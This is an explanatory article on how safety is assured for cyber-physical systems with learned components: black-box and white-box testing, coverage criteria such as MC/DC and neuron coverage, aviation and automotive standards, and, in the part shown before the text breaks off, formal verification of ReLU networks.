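# Safety assurance that depends on a system's internals, and why learned systems resist it

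## What are agnostic and non-agnostic safety assurance?

Safety assurance means producing evidence and arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Aircraft makers do this before a regulator approves a new autopilot, and car makers do it before they sell an automatic braking system. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes certification in aerospace as making a case, backed by evidence, that the system meets the standards for safety and reliability. The system under test is the system whose safety is in question, or the part of it that engineers are examining.

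Non-agnostic methods draw evidence of safety from the system's internals, such as its source code, the equations of its controller or the numbers inside a neural network. Agnostic methods use only the inputs a tester supplies and the outputs the tester observes. Engineers more often call non-agnostic methods "white-box" and agnostic methods "black-box". Grey-box methods use the internals of some parts of the system and only the inputs and outputs of the others. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), which discusses how outsiders can audit AI systems, describes black-box audits as "agnostic" to a system's inner workings.

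### The system and the property

Cars, aircraft, ships and robots are cyber-physical systems, in which software and machinery interact over time. The software is usually a chain of components. A perception component turns sensor data, such as camera images, into estimates of the surroundings, and a planning component uses those estimates to choose actions. A controller does the same at short time scales, for instance by setting brake pressure many times a second. Each action changes the surroundings, the sensors register the change, and the chain runs again, forming a closed loop. *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) uses the example of an emergency braking system, which consists of a camera with an obstacle detector, a controller that works from the car's speed and its distance to the obstacle, and the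 vehicle itself. If the detector misclassifies an image, the controller can issue the wrong braking command.

The obstacle detector in that example is a neural network, a function made up of many simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights little by little until the outputs fit a large set of examples. Nobody writes a rule for what a pedestrian looks like. A part whose behaviour comes from training is called a learned component.

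Before engineers can call any such system safe, they need an exact property to check. A safety property states that a given bad event never happens, while a liveness property states that some good event eventually happens. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) explains that one recorded run containing the bad event refutes a safety property, whereas showing that a liveness property fails takes a formal argument, since the good event might always come later. Its aviation example of a safety property is that two aircraft must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same time, which a computer can check against a recorded flight. Adding a deadline to a liveness property lets a recorded run refute it too. If a vehicle must come within 10 feet of its goal in the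 next 100 seconds, the tester knows after 100 seconds whether it has failed.

A specification is a statement of required behaviour exact enough for such checking. Many engineers write specifications in temporal logic, a formal language with operators for "always", "eventually" and "until".

Verification and validation are easy to confuse, partly because different fields use the words differently. Corso and colleagues define verification as proving that a system meets its requirements, and validation as ensuring that it fulfils its intended purpose in the environment where it will operate. Pezze and Young, in their textbook on software testing, also tie validation to the user's real needs, which they distinguish from conformity to a written specification. For example, a braking system might be proven to keep a car from ever hitting a stationary obstacle and still be poorly suited to a street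 full of cyclists. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) point out in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* that searching a simulator for violations of a formal property counts as verification in one literature and as validation in another.

### The problem in symbols

Corso and colleagues reduce the tester's problem to a few symbols. There is a system M, an environment E and a safety property ψ. The tester can vary certain things in the environment, called disturbances: sensor noise, another driver's behaviour, the weather. A run lasts many time steps, so the tester chooses a whole sequence of disturbances, written x. The system and the rest of the environment stay fixed, which means that x alone settles what happens:

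s = f(x)

Here s is the trajectory, the list of the environment's states from the start of the run to its end. The function f represents everything between the disturbances and the outcome, including the system under test. A trajectory that satisfies the property is in ψ, written s ∈ ψ. If it contains the bad event, then s ∉ ψ and x is a counterexample. Engineers build a probability model p(x) from expert knowledge or recorded data. It gives the likelihood of each sequence x in the operating domain, meaning the roads, weather, traffic or airspace where the system is supposed to work.

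Three tasks follow from this picture. Falsification means finding any x for which f(x) ∉ ψ. Most-likely failure analysis means finding, among all such x, the one with the highest p(x). Failure probability estimation means working out how often failures would occur if disturbances arose as p(x) describes:

P(fail) = E[1{f(x) ∉ ψ}]

The term in braces is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over p(x). Formal verification, a fourth and harder task that Corso and colleagues leave out of their survey, means proving that f(x) ∈ ψ for every disturbance sequence x in the allowed set. Ordinary testing shows this only for the finite number of sequences tested.

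The most useful task depends on the domain. Corso told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that falsification, the search for any failure, suits the most risk-averse industries, such as aviation, but sets too low a bar for a car in city traffic. For example, if a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead of a car travelling at 20 metres per second, no braking system can prevent the collision. A search for any failure would therefore succeed, but engineers would learn very little from it. They would learn more from the most likely failure or the failure rate.

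### Access to a system and use of that access

The expression s = f(x) applies whether or not anyone can look inside f. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) use the black-box assumption in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* to mean that one can interact with the system only by passing inputs and observing outputs. A white-box method requires information about the system's internals to prove safety properties.

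People who audit AI models classify audits by what the auditor can access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as the ability to design inputs, query the system and analyse its outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the activations (the intermediate values a network computes), the gradients (how the output shifts when a number inside the network changes slightly) and the ability to train the model further. Grey-box access is partial access to the internals, such as some of the activations. The paper also defines outside-the-box access, which covers documentation, training data and the developer's own test results.

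An engineer who has all of a system's code may still run agnostic tests, and Corso and colleagues note that it can make sense to treat a white-box system as a black box when knowledge of its design does not help. Knowledge of a system's internals can also be useful for finding failures, as well as for proofs. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2023) describes a non-agnostic method that produces counterexamples but no proof. It uses the known equations of motion and their gradients to steer the search for failures. The method was tested on a pendulum controller, a driving scenario and a lunar lander, and in every experiment it needed fewer samples than the black-box baselines and covered more of the parameter space. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation* (2026), by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, teaches sampling and formal methods within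 a single framework.

### Three reasons for calling a system a black box

"Black box" is also a description of systems, and there it covers three situations with different remedies.

Sometimes the testers don't know a system's internals. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) gives the basic definition of a black box as something whose inner mechanisms are unknown to the investigator. Industrial products contain many such parts. Dreossi and colleagues mention third-party components with poor specifications, and models in languages such as C++ or Simulink whose exact meaning nobody has defined. Documentation or patient reverse engineering can remedy this kind of ignorance.

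In other cases, the maker knows the internals but conceals them. Sitorus and colleagues describe ship simulations that combine models from several companies, each compiled into machine code so that the others can run it without reading the algorithm. A Stanford AI Lab blog post describes a more extreme case, in which testers found failures in an aircraft collision avoidance system without seeing the simulator's state. They could control only the seed of its random number generator. The post suggests that this approach may suit organisations that do not want to reveal how their system works. A contract, a court or a regulator can require makers to disclose internals concealed in this way.

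In the remaining case, the internals are accessible but too complex to reason about. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) distinguishes this complexity from secrecy. She defines a black box as a function that is either too complicated for any human to comprehend or proprietary, and says deep neural networks tend to be black boxes because of their complexity. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, is a black box because it is secret. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) reports that the tool's documentation indicates the model would not be too complicated to understand.

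A neural network usually belongs to the complex group for its developers, who can print every weight. The weights interact nonlinearly, and *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) argues that even knowing every value, it is almost impossible to understand or predict how a particular input becomes a particular output. For outsiders, the same network is usually a concealed system. Casper and colleagues reported that, as of January 2024, outside audits of the leading proprietary AI models had relied on black-box access and limited documentation. If the developer shares the weights, the network is no longer concealed from outsiders, but they face the same complexity as the developer.

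Access to weights and gradients is still an improvement, since it allows stronger searches for failures. Casper and colleagues quote a claim Google made while lobbying the European Union in 2021, that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. They call the claim unsubstantiated. A network's behaviour depends mostly on its weights and very little on the program that runs them, so the claim has some force for source code but does not justify withholding the weights.

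### A braking car, worked both ways

Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The brakes take effect half a second after the obstacle comes within braking range. This delay includes the wait for the next sensor reading, the computation and the brake hydraulics. The brakes then slow the car by 8 metres per second every second. The car covers 20 × 0.5 = 10 m during the delay and 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 m while braking, so it needs 35 m to stop.

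The controller is one line of code that brakes fully, and keeps braking, once the estimated distance is 40 m or less. The car is safe as long as the estimate never exceeds the true distance by more than 5 m. The true distance shrinks continuously as the car approaches. When it reaches 35 m, the estimate is at most 40 m, so the car has started braking by then. It travels no more than 35 m from that point, so it stops at the obstacle or short of it. In the symbols used above, x is the sequence of sensor errors, s is the shrinking distance and ψ is the statement that the car never runs into the obstacle. The proof covers every x that keeps to the 5 m limit, and it doesn't require running the car.

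Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, proved a far more general version with KeYmaera, a program that checks such proofs by computer. Their robot steers along curves and may accelerate, and the obstacles may move. For a robot at constant speed v, with braking power b, reaction time ε and stationary obstacles, their condition for driving on reduces to

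distance > v²/(2b) + εv + Δ

where Δ bounds the error in the robot's measurement of its own position. The numbers above give 25 + 10 + 5 = 40 m. The theorem holds for all values of the symbols at once, and it shows the price of each assumption. If the obstacle may approach at up to 10 metres per second, the same formula gains two terms and the threshold rises from 40 m to 70 m. If a wet road halves the braking power, the 25 m becomes 50 m.

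With a simple range sensor, the non-agnostic argument is complete or nearly complete. The code is one line, the physics is a school formula, and the 5 m limit can come from the sensor's specification. But that limit is an empirical claim, and it fails if a radar misses an obstacle altogether. Mitsch and colleagues note that if the limit holds only with some probability, safety also holds only with some probability. They add that a proof cannot establish whether its model is realistic.

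An engineer might now replace the range sensor with a camera and a neural network that estimates distance from the image. The code and the physics stay the same, and the proof still holds if the estimate never exceeds the true distance by more than 5 m, but nothing now supports that condition. To prove it, the engineer would have to show that the network meets it on every image the camera could deliver anywhere in the operating domain. Dreossi and colleagues count the possible colour images of 1000 × 600 pixels as 256 to the power of 1,800,000, a number with more than four million digits. Most of these images are meaningless noise, and no formula identifies those that show a stopped lorry 38 m away in the rain. The weights are all available, and techniques for proving things about networks exist, but no individual weight represents a lorry or a distance in metres.

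The tester therefore tries a sample of conditions. Each test sets the light, the weather and the type of obstacle, runs the approach in a simulator or on a track, and compares the estimated distance with the true one. Search algorithms can choose the conditions better than random sampling can. Suppose the estimate is 10 m too long on a wet evening. The rule then takes effect at a true distance of 30 m, the car has 20 m left when the brakes engage, and it hits the obstacle at about 9 metres per second. That single run refutes the safety property. Ten thousand runs with no error above 3 m would be encouraging, but they would not prove the condition for images that nobody tried.

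The network can break its condition without causing a crash. An estimate of 90 m at a true distance of 80 m exceeds the 5 m error limit but does no harm, because the car doesn't need to brake yet. Dreossi and colleagues designed their method to distinguish a component's error from a system's failure. One program looks for images that the network misclassifies, and another checks whether the mistake would lead the whole car to violate its property. Underestimating the distance doesn't violate ψ either. If the network reports 40 m on an empty road, the car brakes unnecessarily but ψ still holds. Even a car that never moves satisfies ψ. For this reason, Mitsch and colleagues also prove liveness properties, which establish that their safe robot can still reach its goal.

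Moss and colleagues tested a neural network that detects runways in camera images for an autonomous cargo aircraft, without examining the network's internals. They varied the angle of approach and the distance to the runway, generated the matching image in simulation, and recorded whether the network missed the runway. They used these runs to estimate a failure probability, and they report that the method is already in use to supplement certification by the US Federal Aviation Administration. The estimate covers only simulated approaches that vary in angle and distance.

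### What each kind of method requires

When Corso and colleagues write that black-box methods do not require a "system specification", they mean a description of how the system works inside. A tester still needs a safety property to tell failure from success, though Mitsch and colleagues observe that an informal requirement can be enough for testing, while a proof requires a logical formula. Agnostic methods depend on running the system many times, which is slow and sometimes dangerous on real roads, so most of them require a simulator. They also work best when runs are repeatable, because engineers cannot replay a failure to find its cause if the same x can end in a crash one day and a safe stop the next.

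Agnostic proof is possible in principle for systems with few enough inputs to test them all. Corso and colleagues note that most cyber-physical systems would require a prohibitively large or infinite number of samples.

| | Non-agnostic | Grey-box | Agnostic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Code, equations or weights | Internals of some parts, inputs and outputs of the rest | Inputs and outputs only |
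| Usable model of the system | Yes, and simple enough to analyse | For the open parts; an assumption, such as the 5 m limit, can stand in for the rest | No |
| Specification | Exact | Exact for any proof | At least a pass-or-fail rule for each run |
| Simulator | Not for a proof, which uses equations for the surroundings | Usually, to test the closed parts | Usually; the alternative is real-world trials |
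| Repeatable runs | Not for a proof | For the closed parts | Yes, to replay and study failures |
| Proof | Yes, about the model | Yes, if the assumption holds | Only where a tester can try every input |
| Counterexample | Often | Yes | Yes |
| Probability of failure | Only with a probability model of the disturbances | With such a model | An estimate, with such a model |

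## What do safety standards expect to see inside a system, and what can a learned component show?

Safety standards were written for software like the one-line braking rule in the last example. An assessor can read the rule, trace it to a requirement and check that the tests exercise it. DO-178C governs this work for software on board civil aircraft, and ISO 26262 governs it for the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles, including their software.

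Both standards require more rigour where a failure could do more harm. DO-178C has five levels, and level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic. ISO 26262 has four automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), from A (lowest) to D (highest). Engineers set the ASIL from the probability that people are exposed to the hazard, the driver's ability to control it and the severity of the outcome (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018, *Safely Entering the Deep*).

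### Evidence from ordinary code

Aviation assessors start with traceability. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, developers must connect the software's behaviour to documented requirements and show by testing that it meets each one. In the strictest projects, the links reach individual lines of code. Gaps in these links reveal requirements that were never implemented and code that no requirement calls for.

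An engineer who did not write the program then reviews the code, asking what each part is for. A static analysis tool also examines the code without running it, looking for faults such as division by zero or reading past the end of a list.

Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests exercise. Under DO-178C, engineers write tests from the requirements, then measure which parts of the program those tests reached. An unreached part means a test is missing, a requirement is missing or the code should not be there. Engineers can therefore use coverage to check the requirements and the code against each other, as well as to measure testing effort.

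The simplest measure, statement coverage, shows whether every statement has run. Decision coverage shows whether every yes-or-no decision has come out both ways. DO-178C requires a stricter measure, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), at level A, and ISO 26262 highly recommends it at ASIL D.

### MC/DC on a three-part test

*A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) is the usual introduction to the method, with contributors from NASA, Rockwell Collins, Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration. A condition is a single true-or-false item, and a decision is the whole expression built from conditions. According to a UT Dallas lecture slide, the tests must use every entry and exit of the program, give every condition both values, give every decision both outcomes, and show that each condition can change the decision's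 outcome while the others stay fixed.

Suppose the braking rule now has two sensors to confirm that the obstacle is real:

brake if (distance ≤ 40 m) and (radar confirms or camera confirms)

Three conditions allow 2³ = 8 combinations. Four tests are enough for MC/DC:

| Test | Distance ≤ 40 m | Radar confirms | Camera confirms | Car should brake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
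| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the distance but have different outcomes, so distance alone can change the outcome. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for the radar, and tests 3 and 4 for the camera. The testing-tool maker LDRA notes that n conditions need at least n + 1 tests, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. For 20 conditions, that is at least 21 tests instead of more than a million.

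Suppose the programmer forgot the camera and wrote "brake if distance ≤ 40 m and radar confirms". Tests 1 and 2 run every statement and produce both outcomes, yet the faulty program passes both. It fails test 4, where the car should brake but doesn't.

MC/DC can miss errors too. If the programmer typed 30 instead of 40, and the tests use distances of 20 m and 100 m, all four tests still pass. The tests also omit the case in which both sensors confirm the obstacle at close range. Engineers accept that gap because they can read the line of code and see that it doesn't treat that case differently. The coverage figure is credible because engineers can read the code it covers.

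### The same checks on a network

If a neural network decides whether the camera confirms an obstacle, the program that runs it is short and repeats the same arithmetic for every unit in every layer, often replacing negative results with zero. A single image can execute all of it. *DeepXplore* (2017) measured this with ten randomly chosen inputs per network. The inputs ran every line of the Python code but never activated more than 34% of the units in any network. Full structural coverage of the code is therefore easy to achieve and gives an assessor almost no information, because the program's few branches are the same for a pedestrian, a lorry and an empty road, and none corresponds to a requirement.

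Reviewers also can't check the reasoning behind a learned weight. They can follow the stopping-distance calculation behind a braking threshold of 40 m, but a weight is 0.0173 because that was its value when training stopped. Borg and colleagues note that a modern network may have hundreds of millions of weights, and they conclude that source code review and exhaustive coverage testing do not apply. Static analysis of the program that runs the network can still rule out a crash caused by a bad memory access, but it can't establish that the network recognises a lorry.

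Engineers can trace the requirements for a learned component only partway. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, point out that engineers can state a high-level requirement such as "identify pedestrians" and trace it to the hazard it addresses. Engineers can also specify what data the training set must contain and check the data against that specification. They can't trace the requirement into more detail, because the training set replaces a detailed specification and can never be complete. Good results on the training set don't make up for this, because training fits the network to that same set. For camera images, an exact specification may not be possible, as a later section discusses.

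When a programmer corrects one line of ordinary code, engineers work out what depends on that line and repeat only the affected checks, but retraining a network can change every weight. Salay and colleagues note that training can give a different result even when the data stay the same, and that two trained networks may behave alike while differing greatly in structure. This makes it hard to debug networks and to reuse parts of an earlier safety assessment. A paper on AI for the UN's vehicle regulators, summarised by the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs, treats a retrained system as a new version that needs fresh validation, verification and assessment.

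### Two studies of ISO 26262

Salay and colleagues searched the ten parts of the 2011 edition of ISO 26262 for places where a learned component would need different treatment from other software. They found five, in hazard analysis and in software development. Their most concrete result concerns Part 6, which lists 75 software techniques, 34 of them for individual software units. They sorted those 34 by whether they apply to a learned component as they stand, need adapting, or do not apply.

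About 14 of the standard's 34 techniques, or roughly 40%, do not apply to a neural network. For example, the rule against using one variable name for several purposes has no counterpart in a network. A walk-through, in which colleagues talk through the code together, would need adapting. Most of the techniques that carry over unchanged are black-box ones, such as testing at boundary values, because they do not depend on how the component was built. Exceptions include fault injection, in which testers break links or change weights at random to see what happens. Many of the highly recommended techniques that still apply belong to the lower ASILs, so the loss is greatest at the higher ASILs, where the risk is greatest.

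The 40% figure counts techniques, which three researchers sorted by judgement. It gives a naming rule the same weight as MC/DC, so it does not measure the share of safety lost. Salay and colleagues think some of the loss could be repaired if the standard stated the intent of each technique, such as making the implementation clear, and left the means open. They also found little new in how learned components fail. Whatever goes wrong in training, the result is an incorrect output for some input, which existing failure analysis already handles.

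Their recommendations allow for the errors a learned component will sometimes make. Engineers can require partial specifications, such as a rule that a pedestrian is under nine feet tall, and use them to filter out false detections. They can also install two recognisers trained on different data and treat disagreement as a warning. Salay and colleagues were stricter about end-to-end driving, in which one network turns raw sensor data directly into steering commands. Such a system has no separate units to assess, so they advised that the standard should not encourage it. A follow-up, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), adapted the requirements of Part 6 one by one for components trained on labelled examples, and proposed new ones to fill gaps.

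Borg and colleagues held monthly workshops with automotive experts, which confirmed that ISO 26262 "largely contravenes the nature of DNNs" (deep neural networks). The workshops were part of a project that joined the Swedish research institute RISE with Volvo AB, Volvo Cars and two engineering firms. In parallel, the researchers reviewed the literature, starting from 14 papers and following references backwards and forwards. They then sent a questionnaire to practitioners in safety-critical fields.

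The workshops and survey are evidence of what practitioners in one country believed in about 2018. The researchers describe the workshops as relevant to industry but hard to replicate, and the survey used a convenience sample. Still, the experts' conclusion was much the same as that of the clause-by-clause analysis, which used a different method. Borg and colleagues recommended that carmakers learn from aerospace, test whole systems in simulation and build "safety cages", simpler components that monitor the network and can override it.

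### Neuron coverage as a substitute

If the difficulty is that code coverage measures the wrong thing, perhaps engineers could measure coverage of the network itself. *DeepXplore* made that proposal. Call a unit, or neuron, active on an input x if its output exceeds a threshold t. For a set of test inputs T and a network with N neurons,

neuron coverage = (number of neurons active on at least one x in T) / N

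Neuron coverage is attractive because it reflects what training produced, it differs between networks, and a computer can calculate it for any test set. It also showed that some ordinary test sets leave many neurons inactive. *DeepXplore* ran all 10,000 test images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, through three networks and reached neuron coverage of only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6%. The paper also presents a tool that searches for inputs on which several networks disagree, while trying to activate neurons that earlier tests had left inactive. The tool found thousands of wrong behaviours, though it identifies errors by the disagreement between networks, not by the coverage figure.

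Finer coverage measures followed. K-multisection coverage, described in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), divides the range of values a neuron took during training into k sections and counts how many the tests reach. Boundary coverage counts tests that push a neuron's value outside that range. A version of MC/DC for neural networks checks whether a change of sign in one neuron can independently change the sign of a neuron in the next layer. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that reports all of these measures and applies it to image classifiers and to TaxiNet, a network for autonomous aircraft taxiing.

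*Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) reports earlier experiments in which 25 random inputs brought neuron coverage close to 100%. This is compatible with the 57.7% from 10,000 images because coverage depends on the network and on the threshold t, and raising t can only lower coverage. A percentage reported without the network and the threshold therefore means little. The same paper found that new corner-case failures kept appearing after coverage had reached 100%.

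For example, a network with two neurons might give a wrong answer only when both are active. If one image activates only the first neuron and another activates only the second, coverage is complete but the error never appears. The MC/DC tests above also left out a combination, but an engineer could find the missing case by reading the code.

Larger studies then examined whether higher coverage goes with better testing. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) compared 25 metrics across 100 networks and found the limited correlation stated in its title. In 2020, Harel-Canada and colleagues examined whether neuron coverage is a meaningful measure at all. They added a term to existing attack algorithms (programs that alter an image until the network gets it wrong) to make them also raise neuron coverage. The resulting test sets found fewer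 defects, the images looked less natural, and the networks' wrong answers clustered more on particular classes.

The replies are mixed. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) used a wider range of networks and three criteria of effectiveness, and reached some positive conclusions, including that structural measures can complement measures of how far a test input differs from the training data. The 2022 study, which repeated and extended an earlier experiment with a larger network and higher-resolution images, supports the sceptical view. Tests generated to raise coverage were less effective at uncovering defects than tests generated from the network's gradients. Research on the measures continues. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) starts from the same analogy with code, where tests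 that cover more statements are more likely to reveal a problem.

It would be unfair to reject neuron coverage only because it correlates weakly with fault-finding, since ordinary code coverage is not a strong predictor either. In 2014, Inozemtseva and Holmes generated 31,000 test suites for five large Java programs and found only a low to moderate correlation between coverage and effectiveness after controlling for suite size. But MC/DC also leads engineers from uncovered code to a missing test or requirement, and neuron coverage doesn't do this. No requirement mentions individual neurons, so an inactive one doesn't show an engineer what is missing. Neuron coverage can help a tester vary the inputs, but it can't replace MC/DC for an assessor.

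### What the newer documents require

Standards bodies have mostly responded by asking for different evidence. One kind is process evidence, meaning records of how the developer collected and labelled the data, trained and selected the model, handled changes and checked the work. An assessor can examine these records even when nobody can usefully inspect the model itself. Ordinary software standards already rely heavily on process evidence. However, a careful team can follow every step and still train a network that fails in some conditions, such as one that misses cyclists at dusk.

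Developers usually combine process evidence and test results in a safety case. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) uses a common definition of a safety case: a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The developer chooses the argument and the assessor judges it.

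ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles, in December 2024 as a "publicly available specification", a form it uses for work not yet ready to be a full standard. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, was first published in 2020 and reached its third edition in 2023. It requires a safety case but does not set a minimum level of driving performance.

The UN rules on automated driving take two legal forms with shared technical content. UN Regulation 185 binds the countries that apply it, including EU members and Japan. Global Technical Regulation 26 is a template that countries such as the United States and China may turn into domestic rules. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* and UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the rules were adopted in June 2026, but the legal process for Regulation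 185 is not yet complete. On 30 July the United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's members that the draft will count as adopted after six months, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of them object.

Under the draft texts that regulators approved in January, a manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. It does this through an audited safety management system, a safety case, tests in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and monitoring after sale, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The performance requirements are qualitative, such as the requirement that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the global text sets no quantitative requirements and mandates no particular technology.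 According to GlobalAutoRegs, a Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the UN forum in March that the drafts rely more on management systems, safety cases and monitoring than on strict test methods with pass-or-fail criteria.

In October 2026 Japan asked the drafting group to consider whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, a question that Salay and colleagues raised in 2017. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, Japan's paper cites limited visibility into decisions, poor reproducibility and the difficulty of finding root causes after an accident. In the same month the Netherlands proposed regulating AI through the manufacturer's organisational processes instead, which would avoid AI-specific product tests and new approvals for each model update. The Dutch approach is practical for companies that retrain often, but it leaves much of the re-checking of a changed network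 to the company that changed it.

**Aircraft.** EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, developed the idea of "learning assurance", which means planned steps to find and correct errors in the data and training, and to show that the model performs adequately on inputs it has not seen. In March 2024, the agency published the second issue of its guidance, which covers AI that assists people or works alongside them under their oversight. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, the agency's first proposal for formal rules lays out a generic framework, and a second is to incorporate that framework into the rules for each part of aviation. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported that as of September 2026 the agency had not yet published its responses to comments on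 the first proposal or issued the second.

Industry is writing a companion standard, known as ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. The joint committee behind it was formed in 2019 and began by reviewing how existing standards fit machine learning, in SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021). In August 2025 the committee was aiming to publish the standard in June 2026, according to slides in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). By late October 2026 the standard was still a draft, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page listed 31 December as the target. A supplement on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, is due in mid-2027.

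**Guidance across industries.** The University of York publishes two free guides. AMLAS (2021) covers a single learned component, from its safety requirements through data and training to deployment. SACE covers the whole autonomous system and refers developers to AMLAS for the learned parts. Version 1.1 of SACE (July 2026) mainly revises the verification stage. SACE's argument pattern lets developers support a safety requirement with evidence at the current level of the design, pass it down to the next level, or do both. A developer who can't say anything useful about a subsystem's parts can therefore argue from tests of the whole subsystem.

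The table lists what each document requires for a learned component. "Optional" means developers may, but need not, use such evidence in their argument.

| Document | Evidence from the inside | Evidence from the outside | Evidence about the process |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C and ISO 26262 (written for ordinary code) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Optional | Yes | Yes |
| UL 4600 | Optional | Yes | Yes |
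| EASA learning assurance | In part, through explanations of the model | Yes | Yes |
| ARP6983/ED-324 (draft) | In part, for the code that runs the model | Yes | Yes |
| AMLAS | Optional, through formal verification | Yes | Yes |
| SACE | Left to AMLAS | Yes | Yes |
| UN Regulation 185 and GTR 26 | Optional | Yes | Yes |

### How much of the problem comes from learning?

One objection is that this separates "AI" from "non-AI" assurance too sharply. Suppose a team wrote a pedestrian detector by hand, as thousands of rules about edges and shapes. Every rule could trace to a requirement, pass review and reach full MC/DC, and still nobody could say whether the requirements covered a person carrying a mattress across a wet road at night. Salay and colleagues themselves suggest that pedestrian recognition may be impossible to specify fully, however it is implemented. Most of SACE concerns the operating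 domain, the hazards in it and what happens when the system leaves it, which would need the same attention in a system with no learned parts. Since 2022, carmakers have also had a separate standard, ISO 21448, for hazards that arise without a malfunction, and it applies to both hand-written and learned functions.

The reply is right that nobody can write complete requirements for an open environment, and assessors who forget this overrate conventional methods. The reply is less convincing about repair. When the hand-written detector misses the person with the mattress, an engineer can find the rule responsible, change it and show which other rules the change affects. After retraining a network, the engineer has to test the whole component again.

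Learned systems do not always have to handle an open environment, either. Engineers have trained small networks to reproduce a finished table of collision-avoidance advice for aircraft. The inputs are a few numbers, such as distance and speed, for which engineers can write exact requirements.

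## If every weight is known, why can a neural network not simply be proved safe?

A computer can calculate a collision-avoidance network's advice for any single input in well under a second. But a proof must cover infinitely many inputs, so it can't be done by running the network on one input at a time.

### What a verifier has to decide

A network verifier is a program that takes a network N, a set X of inputs and a set of allowed outputs, and tries to determine whether N(x) is allowed for every x in X. Most verifiers search for an x in X whose output is forbidden. Finding one gives a counterexample, and showing that none exists proves the property.

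A requirement such as "identify pedestrians" does not fit this form. Bollig notes in *Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) that anyone who could define exactly which pictures show a dog would probably not need the network. Other requirements are easy to write down. The most common is local robustness, which requires the network's answer to stay the same when no pixel of a given image changes by more than a small amount ε. Here X is the set of all images within ε of the original.

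A verifier is sound if it never reports a property as proved when the property is false. It is complete if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample. Safety depends on soundness. An incomplete verifier sometimes returns "unknown", which is inconvenient but not misleading.

Most of this research concerns networks built from ReLU units (rectified linear units). If z is the unit's weighted sum of inputs plus a constant, its output is

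ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

When z is positive, the unit is active and passes z on unchanged. Otherwise it outputs 0. If the pattern of active units were fixed, the whole network would reduce to a linear function, which is quick to check against linear limits. But the pattern of active units changes across X.

### A proof by hand

Take a network with one input and two units:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 1

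Suppose an engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. The simplest method, interval bounds, computes a lowest and highest value for each unit and combines them. ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each lie between 0 and 1, which gives an upper bound of 2 for y. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property.

The true maximum is 1. An output of 2 would require x to be 1 and −1 at once. The interval method allows this because it does not track that both units share one input. The set it computes is an over-approximation, which contains every possible output and some impossible ones.

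Splitting the problem at x = 0 fixes the proof. For x from 0 to 1, the second unit outputs 0, so y = x, which is at most 1. For x from −1 to 0, the first unit outputs 0, so y = −x, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, which proves the property.

### Tighter bounds

A verifier can often avoid splitting by using sloping lines as bounds. Suppose a unit's input z ranges from l to u, with l negative and u positive. The output then lies below the straight line that joins its values at the two ends, and above any line through the origin with a slope α between 0 and 1:

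αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

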